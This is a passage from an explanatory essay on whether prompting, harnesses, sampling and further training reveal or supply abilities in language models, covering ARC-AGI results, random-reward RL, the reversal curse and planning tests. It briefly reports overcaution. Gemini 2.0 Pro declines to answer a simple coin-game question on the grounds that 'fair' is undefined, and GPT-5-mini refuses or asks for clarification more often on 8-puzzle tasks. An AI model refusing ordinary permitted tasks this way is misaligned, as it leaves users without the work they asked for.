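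Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The contrast between the networks is large enough to trust, so there's no general answer to how much pretraining contributes. A third system supports the VARC result. CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time with no pretraining or outside data, solves about 20% to 34% of ARC's original puzzles, according to ARC Prize.

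More ARC-like data still helps. VARC's developers had reported a score of 54.5% after pretraining it on about 400,000 generated examples. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out those examples, and their best VARC score was 14.5 points lower, probably mainly because of the missing data.

These experiments only suggest what to look for in Llama. A suitable network can learn many puzzles' rules from their examples alone, so a good score after test-time training doesn't show that the model could find those rules before that training. Deciding whether a method reveals an ability or supplies it requires more general criteria.

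### Reasoning models and a second set of puzzles

If anything, test-time training supports what Chollet and colleagues claimed about fixed weights, since scores rose when the weights could adapt to each puzzle. A stronger challenge to their claim came at the end of 2024 from a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Later models have scored higher.

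OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. Those puzzles exist to teach the format and the basic concepts, so using them is fair, but the result doesn't show what o3 could have done without ARC practice. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was also different. Still, 87.5% is far above what the claim about fixed weights implies. It refutes the broad claim that such models can't solve new puzzles of this kind, though it doesn't overturn the low scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4o with direct prompting.

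In March 2025, ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and the original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. People with no special training can solve the new puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each one. The methods that had worked on the first set did much worse on the second. TRM scored about 8%, compared with the roughly 45% its developer reports on ARC-AGI-1, and CompressARC scored about 4%. Learning rules that combine several steps may take more than a few minutes of training on three examples.

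A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its system as a model with 4 billion weights that used the same combination as before, synthetic puzzles and test-time training. Under the rules in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), systems had 12 hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle, with no internet access. The winning score is therefore a record only for small systems under these conditions. The best commercial models run outside the competition, so the score doesn't indicate how well they perform.

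ARC Prize tests commercial models on both sets without tools. The model receives the puzzle and returns a grid. That keeps scores comparable, but a system like Greenblatt's would have to compete in a separate category.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The third version, ARC-AGI-3 (2026), replaces single puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things out. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. In early results on the official test, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%.

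OpenAI suspected the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) identifies two problems. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of the history when it grew past 175,000 characters.

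OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced long histories with a summary, a step it calls compaction. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models. The new score is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so these two settings didn't account for all of Sol's difficulty.

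ARC Prize has since adopted two harnesses of its own. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also lets a model use memory features that its developer built, including preserved private reasoning and compaction. Neither harness lets the model run code.

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with both. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are for the semi-private games, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

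| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different rows. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. A tester who used only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that solves nearly everything with better memory. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

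Effort affects the score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to think harder to recover it. But the first row doesn't fit this explanation well. If "none" means that Astra produces no private reasoning, there is nothing to preserve, and the difference of more than 60 points must come from how the two harnesses handle the game's history. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from the effect of handling the history differently.

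In the discussion that followed, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW had published the comparison without a warning. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large change in the model. The further rise to 99.9% came mostly from the harness.

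Which harness is fairer depends on the claim being tested. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score matters more for the claim that a model *cannot* learn an unfamiliar game. The harness that produced it is also closer to the human test in one respect, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the people tested had no notepad or code, so neither harness reproduces their situation exactly.

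With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people even when they succeeded. It reports that brute-force methods still do, but that the strongest models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have found the rules.

Hiding earlier moves helped MAKER with the Tower of Hanoi, where every prompt included the strategy. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model learns the rules from its earlier moves, so a harness that discards those moves also discards what the model has learned.

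## Was the ability already in the model, or did the method supply it?

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games and GPT-4o scored 43% on the original ARC puzzles, and each had scored far lower with the same weights in another setup. Astra's harness mainly let the model keep more of its own reasoning and history. GPT-4o's setup ran about 2,000 programs per puzzle and discarded those that failed on the examples. GPT-4o's score depended more on software outside the model, so it is weaker evidence that the ability was already in the weights.

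### From a fixed phrase to further training

This table puts six elicitation methods in order, starting with the one that adds least.

| Method | What it adds | What a success shows about the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase, such as "Let's think step by step" | Nothing about the particular problem | The model could already do the task and needed a cue |
| Solved examples | The format, the possible answers and sometimes the rule | The model could do the task or pick it up from a few examples |
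| A written procedure | The method | The model can follow the method, but might not have found it |
| Many samples and a checker | More chances, and a judgment of which answer is right | The model sometimes produces the right answer, but may not recognize it |
| Outside code | The calculation | The model can turn the problem into a program |
| Further training | Changed weights | The old weights were a good enough starting point for this training |

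This order of methods is rough, because the amount of help each one gives can vary. A solved example that nearly duplicates the test question gives away more than a general procedure does, and drawing two thousand samples helps more than drawing ten.

The same fixed phrase can raise one model's score and lower another's. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made several models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The models couldn't run code, so they wrote a program and then guessed its output. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the phrase raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The phrase contains no hint about any problem, so Qwen's extra 15 points must come from its weights. But a tester who used the phrase for every model would have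 underestimated Llama's score by more than half.

Methods further down the table support narrower conclusions. Every prompt in MAKER's million-move solution contained the strategy, so the result shows only that gpt-4.1-mini can apply a given rule to a position. When Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers by writing a program, the computer running the program did the carrying. VARC solved over a third of its ARC puzzles after test-time training with no pretraining, so success after such training may not depend at all on the starting weights.

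### Three tests of the help

A tester can first check whether the help given to the model contains the solution. "Let's think step by step" doesn't. Worked examples with invalid steps helped Codex nearly as much as valid ones, so Codex can't have been copying sound logic from the invalid examples. The Tower of Hanoi strategy contains the solution, because a very simple program could solve the puzzle by following it.

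This test is harder to apply when the help contains part of the solution. Asking GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know about the curtains reduces the possible answers to two. A checker can provide even more information, because picking one of 256 samples conveys up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits, while naming one answer out of 100 takes only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A perfect checker with enough samples can therefore supply the whole answer, even though the prompt doesn't contain it.

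Another test is whether the gain carries over to different kinds of problems. This matters a great deal for an experiment by Shao and colleagues. In the usual reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with the right final answer, and training makes rewarded solutions more likely. Shao and colleagues assigned rewards by coin toss instead. Training on these random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

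The gain was 10.2 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after Qwen's release, random and other flawed rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Much of the gain may therefore have come from problems in Qwen's training data, or from very similar ones.

The AIME result also shows the test's limits. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points means little. A gain can also fail to carry over because the new problems are harder. More importantly, the test separates a general skill from memorized answers, but it can't show whether the skill is new, since a skill learned during training could carry over just as well.

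The remaining test is whether an equally long but uninformative prompt does as well. Kojima and colleagues' irrelevant sentences did nothing for text-davinci-002, so the meaning of the step sentence mattered. Shao and colleagues got a stranger result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 (%) | Answers in readable form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4 | 78.9 |
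| Longer instructions from another research group | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| "Lorem ipsum" filler of similar length | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page, outperformed every real prompt that Shao and colleagues tried. Readable formatting doesn't explain the difference, because even among the readable answers, about 82% were right with the filler, compared with 66% with the longer instructions and 63% with the default ones.

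The filler has no mathematical content, so it can't have supplied any ability. The weights must already have held the answers or the means to find them. For the same reason, a researcher who gained 12 points by switching from the default instructions to longer ones shouldn't readily assume that the content of the longer instructions caused the gain.

This test's weakness is that filler isn't neutral. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a question, substantially lowers the base models' scores. The filler may simply have disrupted that harmful effect. Shao and colleagues also note that randomly chosen filler doesn't always help.

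### What repeated sampling shows

Researchers who want to know whether a model can solve a problem at all often let it try many times. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right. The formula is the one for GPT-4o's 2,048 programs per puzzle, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and it turns small probabilities into large ones:

| Chance of success per try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
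|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

A high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct, means little until the tester has compared it with guessing. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries looks incapable on an ordinary test, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. A program that picks blindly from 100 possible answers has the same chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and blind guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time.

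One way to guard against lucky guesses is to use tasks that nobody can guess, such as writing programs that have to pass a series of tests. The other is to read the model's reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for GSM8K problems that a base model (one with pretraining only) solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. For 24 of 25 such problems, the model reached the right answer through correct reasoning at least once. The same was true for 5 of 6 of the hardest AIME problems, after they set aside one unclear case. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that the base model was just guessing.

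Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% (with 95% confidence), and all 256 tries normally use the same prompt, so they don't test whether a different one would work.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

A model can also hold information that almost never appears in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. Another language model marked every answer right or wrong.

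They then scored the answers in two ways. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" to the question whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear classifier, a simple weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it processes the question with an answer attached. Knowledge of a fact is

K = the share of (right answer, wrong answer) pairs in which the right answer scores higher

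One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs, and the probability of "True" was higher for it in five. The classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly. The expected answer, "Volvo Buses", had never appeared in 1,000 samples.

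The classifier beat the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. Its average relative lead was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

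Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on about 2,000 questions with known answers, separate from the test questions, and made sure that these didn't reveal the test facts. The classifier is a weighted sum, and it couldn't supply a fact that was missing from its training data, such as who makes a Volvo bus, so that information must have come from the model. The classifier could still have learned general signs of a plausible answer, which would help it on some questions.

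Calling this "knowledge" is debatable, since ranking an answer first in a list is easier than recalling it. The hidden part is also hard to use. Choosing the answer the classifier ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the list would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing them. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, so a better prompt might bring out some of the answers that never appeared.

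### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Much of reasoning models' success comes from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. If this training only makes existing abilities more reliable, then many failures of earlier models occurred because the methods used didn't elicit abilities the models already had.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries. The base models' prompts contained no solved examples, and adding some might have raised their scores further.

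An invented pair of problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training concentrates probability on solutions that already work fairly often, and rarer ones can disappear. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, the one-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell. They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

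That goes further than the evidence. They measured how likely the trained model's solutions already were under the base model, but only for two AIME problems with 16 solutions each. They also leave open whether much longer training would change the result. Still, the same reversal appears in several model families, and in programming, where lucky guesses can't explain it.

#### Gains from random rewards

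The coin-toss experiment looks like even better evidence for this side, because random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training on random rewards, the share with Python rose to as much as 95.6%. The training seems to have made the model use Python more often, which already worked well, much as the Python phrase did without any training.

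Shao and colleagues trace Qwen's gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. They calculate that the limit favors whatever the model already does often. With clipping switched off, random rewards brought no meaningful gain on average. Others doubt that clipping is the cause. Another possible explanation is that Qwen had memorized some of the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. If memorization explains the gains, random rewards did bring out something already in the weights, but part of it was memorized test material. Random rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo 2, another open model, or made them worse.

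In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems to avoid testing on memorized ones. They took versions of OLMo 2 saved during its training and trained each with correct rewards and, separately, with random rewards. Neither kind of reward helped the versions from early in pretraining. The version from the end of pretraining still solved only 2.5% of the problems before this added training, but correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

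A little later, after the developers switched to more selective training data, the starting score was 13.5% and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. The effect is real but erratic, with averages ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve saved versions from this phase.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the starting weights made the difference by training two versions of the model on identical stored solutions with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of pretraining, and the later one was the first saved after the switch in training data. With solutions written by the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With solutions written by the later version, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Since the training signal was the same, the extra improvement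 must depend on something already in the later weights.

Mao and colleagues call what training can get out of a model its reachability:

reachability(weights; budget) = the highest expected score over all allowed training procedures

This has the same form as the maximum over a set of elicitation methods, and also depends on what the tester allows. A current score can be a poor predictor of it. For example, two saved versions that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

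The 79.5-point jump is also the best evidence for the other side of the dispute, because at that stage the model needed feedback about which answers were right. It must already have solved some problems in its samples, or there would have been no correct answers to reward. But Mao and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so the experiment doesn't show how rare those successes were.

#### Abilities built from parts

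*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities the base model lacked by making it better at the individual steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It completes the task about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰), so 256 tries would almost never produce a success. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

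The original model could already produce every step, but sampling the complete solution in one piece was impractical. Training directly on the full task wouldn't have worked either, because the model would almost never have earned a reward. This fits the finding in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behavior enough probability.

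*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) challenges Yue and colleagues more directly, reporting gains in both one-try scores and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method finds problems near the limit of what the model can solve, provides teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning.

The curriculum method shows that training can extend what a model solves in 256 tries, but some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raises the trained model's score at every number of tries they tested. They attribute this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher. Running the same curriculum without the teacher's guidance would show how much the rewards contribute by themselves.

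## Which failures survived better prompting?

A negative result deserves more trust once researchers have tried hard to overturn it. They have tried this with four well-known failures: ignoring a negative word in an instruction, failing to recall a fact in reverse, missing a small change in a familiar problem, and failing to plan a series of moves. New wordings, solved examples and other help raised some of the scores but did not fully fix any of the four.

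### Requests for a wrong answer

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, took nine existing tests and reversed the request in each prompt, usually by changing one word. For example, "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" became a request for an inappropriate ending. In an invented item of this kind, "The glass fell on the stone floor, so" can end with "it broke" or "it sang", and "it sang" is the correct answer to the changed prompt.

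They tested GPT-3 and OPT, a similar family of models from Meta, in several sizes. Larger models did better with the original prompts and worse with the negated ones, and the average of the two stayed at about 50%. A model that ignores the changed word would get exactly this average. It picks the same option both times, so if its accuracy with the original prompt is a, then

accuracy with the negated prompt = 1 − a

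average = (a + 1 − a) / 2 = 50%

If a larger model raises a from 60% to 80%, its negated score has to fall from 40% to 20%. The decline with size therefore doesn't mean that larger models understand "inappropriate" less well. They are better at the original task, and the changed word still makes no difference to them. (The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest running at the time, collected tasks on which larger models do worse.)

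Jang and colleagues then tried several remedies. OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT models improved only a little. Solved examples in the prompt helped the largest GPT-3 on factual questions but left the other averages near 50%. Fine-tuning small OPT models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts and lowered their scores on the original prompts by about as much. That isn't surprising, because a model trained only on requests for wrong answers can learn to give wrong answers regardless of the prompt. Training on both original and negated prompts would have been a better test. Three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the questions beat the best method by 31.3 points.

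The failure to follow negated prompts didn't last. Text-davinci-002 lost most of its arithmetic accuracy when Kojima and colleagues asked it to reach an incorrect answer, so the word "incorrect" clearly had an effect. Today's chat models will readily give a wrong answer on request. New models probably account for most of the change, but perhaps not all of it, because text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned like the InstructGPT models that did badly. Jang and colleagues used only one negated wording per test. Their prompts also end with one of the options, which suggests that they compared the options' probabilities. An absurd ending is unlikely text whatever the instruction, so this scoring works against a model that has understood the request.

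### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Some facts always had the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others always had the description first. Each set contained 30 facts, each paraphrased 30 ways. They then asked about the facts in both orders, using ten wordings that GPT-3 hadn't seen in training. The table gives the percentage of exact answers from the largest GPT-3.

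| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A model that had learned that Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time" couldn't name her when asked who directed it. Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data, as Gwern did with parity, in three runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. None of the 12 differences was statistically significant, and the random name was slightly more likely in 11 of the runs, so the probabilities gave no sign of a right answer that a better question might have brought out.

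The researchers also tried changing the training. They added other facts in both orders so that the models could learn the pattern, increased the data from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, varied the training settings, and repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-1. Accuracy on the reversed facts stayed near zero.

But models can answer the reversed question when the prompt contains "A is B". They can make the inference, so the failure is in recalling a fact from B when they learned it starting from A.

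The training objective explains why. For a sentence that mentions A and then B, training raises

log P(A, B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A)

and neither term on the right is P(A | B), the probability a model needs for the reversed question. In probability theory, Bayes' rule ties these quantities together. A language model, however, computes P(B | A) and P(A | B) in separate passes from different inputs, and nothing in ordinary training forces the two to agree.

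#### Real people and other prompts

The evidence from real facts is weaker. When asked about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries was enough. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text stated these facts in each order. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions because of its privacy training, though Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap.

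Prompting makes some difference here. In a post about the paper, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 sometimes gets the Tom Cruise question right with other prompts. A commenter suggested having the model recall contexts in which a person appears and then pick the answer from those, which could turn a backward question into several forward ones. This might well work for a famous actor, but a model can hardly list every person whose mother it could name.

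The multiple-choice results in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) fit this account. Models could often answer the reversed question when the answer was among the options. A model can start from each listed name and check which one leads to the description, so it only has to use the fact in the direction it learned. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment on hidden knowledge also found that models recognized answers more easily than they produced them.

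#### The dispute over training format

*Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication*, an undated blog post, attributes the result to the format of the training data. According to the post, the researchers put the question in the user's message and the answer in the assistant's, and chat models learn mainly from the assistant's message. The blogger trained a model on invented books and authors with all the information in the assistant's message, and reports that the model could then answer in both directions.

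This misdescribes the main experiment. Berglund and colleagues used GPT-3 base models and Llama-1, not chat models, and they trained on the whole text, including the prompt, so moving the fact between the prompt and the rest of the text can't explain their result. The blogger's experiment could still be a counterexample under different conditions, but the post doesn't make clear whether the assistant's messages ever put the author before the book. If they did, the model had seen both orders and didn't have to infer one from the other. A convincing replication would also need to show that the model gives the right name for each book, not just that it has become more likely to output names from the training data.

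#### What removed the failure

Changes to training have worked much better than changes to prompts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama 0%, but a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used every training text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept whole, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

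Such methods may not make a model store a fact in a single, reversible form, as a person might be expected to. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal works only if the training makes the model predict A as well as B. Their measurements of the models' internals suggest that the two directions are stored separately. On this evidence, the reversal curse remains a property of ordinary left-to-right training, although current models seldom show it on well-known facts because their training text probably contains them in both orders.

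Some swapped sentences are unfair tests because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. A model that learns Lisbon is a city, for example, shouldn't answer "Lisbon" whenever someone asks for a city. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each invented person a unique description.

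### Familiar problems with one condition changed

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got a modified river problem wrong by giving the answer to the original version. In the original, a boat travels at 15 km/h in still water, the current flows at 3 km/h, and the boat sails downstream from A to B in 8 hours. The task is to find how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km downstream and returns at 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the modified version, the boat *drifts* from A to B, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours, but o1 still answered 12.

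This pair illustrates the design of RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Recitation over Reasoning*. It contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of picture problems. Each pair has a familiar puzzle and a slightly changed version that needs a different solution. In the picture pairs, the familiar puzzle is often a well-known optical illusion.

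Yan and colleagues considered that models might be treating the changes as typing errors. They therefore told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. They also tried solved examples, using either five other modified problems or the original version of the problem at hand. These are the percentages of correct answers on the text problems:

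| Prompt | o1 | GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.3 | 86.5 |
| Modified problem | 29.9 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| Modified, with the instruction to be literal | 41.0 | 37.2 | 35.4 | 26.3 |
| Modified, after five other modified problems | 43.9 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 27.8 |
| Modified, after the original, with the instruction | 49.4 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 29.0 |

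The best prompt raised o1's score on the modified problems by almost 20 points but left it 37 points below its score on the originals. Prompting helped less on picture problems. The literal instruction raised o1's average on the modified picture problems from 18.6% to 23.5%, or from 29.8% to 42.1% when one correct answer out of five was enough.

The instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Pro's score by 11 points on the modified text problems but lowered it by 37 points on the originals, apparently because the model became too strict. When asked whether a simple coin game was fair, for example, it declined to answer on the grounds that the problem didn't define "fair".

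#### Are the changed problems fair?

Readers could reasonably suspect a mistake in some of the modified problems. In one, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive away from each other, and the question is how many hours they will take to meet. The expected answer is that they never will. Yan and colleagues' English translation is less clear than the Chinese original. It has the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which could also describe cars driving towards each other, and GPT-4.5's answer included a note about this ambiguity.

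Questions without a solution are not the main reason for the low scores, though. Of the 158 text problems, 32 have no solution, and o1 got 13.8% of these right. Its overall score of 29.9% implies that it got about 34% of the others right, which is still very low. The boat problem, for example, has a solution, and nothing in it suggests a mistake.

The size of the drop needs more caution. Yan and colleagues chose original problems that the leading models could already solve, so almost any new set would look harder by comparison. They also used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and had to tell it emphatically not to question the answer key because otherwise it favored the familiar solution over the correct one. This supports their claim, but it also makes GPT-4o a slightly worrying choice of grader.

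They conclude that the models recite solutions instead of reasoning. This is too strong for o1, which could often find the new solution. With the literal instruction, it got 57% of the modified text problems right at least once in five tries. In the boat problem, changing "sails" to "drifting" or "floating" didn't help, but o1 noticed the difference when the problem contained both words, so a slightly stronger signal was enough to stop it from using the familiar solution.

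DeepSeek-R1 is a better example of a failure that survived better prompting. The best of these prompts raised its score by only about 6 points, and it never scored above 11% on problems without a solution. R1 and o1 both use long reasoning, but they did about as well on the modified problems as models that answered without it.

All these models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about 2026 models. The weakness persisted to some extent, since newer models gave wrong answers about the misspelled "strawberry," which is also a familiar question with one detail changed.

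### Sliding tiles and stacked blocks

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty square on a 3-by-3 board. A move slides a neighboring tile into the empty square, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. This board takes three moves, with tiles 8, 5 and 6:

```
1 2 3      1 2 3      1 2 3      1 2 3
4 8 5  →   4 _ 5  →   4 5 _  →   4 5 6
7 _ 6      7 8 6      7 8 6      7 8 _
```

The 8-puzzle has 181,440 solvable boards, and the hardest need 31 moves. An ordinary search program can solve any of them, so a model that can run code only has to write one. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) didn't allow code in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* because they wanted to test whether models could plan by themselves.

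They gave four models the same 50 random boards and tried three prompts. One contained only the rules. Another added three boards with step-by-step solutions. The longest showed the same three boards being solved by a search that estimates, for each possible move, how far the tiles would be from their places. After a failure, the models got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last legal position. The table gives the percentage of boards solved.

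| Model | Rules only | Worked solutions | Worked search | Best score with further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | About 8 | 22 | 30 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | About 8 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step-by-step examples clearly helped GPT-5-Thinking. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the examples made GPT-5-mini and Gemini worse, but the evidence is weak because the test used only 50 boards. Gemini's score fell by one board and GPT-5-mini's by at most three. However, GPT-5-mini refused to answer or asked for clarification much more often with the examples.

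GPT-5-Thinking also had a lot of outside help in reaching 68%. A program checked every move, reported which one had failed, and let the model continue from the last good position. The prompt included the length of the shortest solution. On average, each board the model solved this way took 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached their best scores just by continuing from the last legal position, with no information about the mistake.

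#### The move checker

In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves, and the model only had to choose one. The program made the move and asked again, up to 50 times. No model solved any of the boards. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every game, and GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the 50-move limit. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models can't plan even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

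But the new arrangement also prevented the model from passing a plan to its next turn or seeing which positions it had already visited. The prompt contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and the model could reply only with a number. The instructions prohibited undoing the last move, but the model could still return to an earlier board, for example by moving the empty square three times around the same four squares. As with GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC-AGI-3, discarding the model's earlier work may have caused part of the failure.

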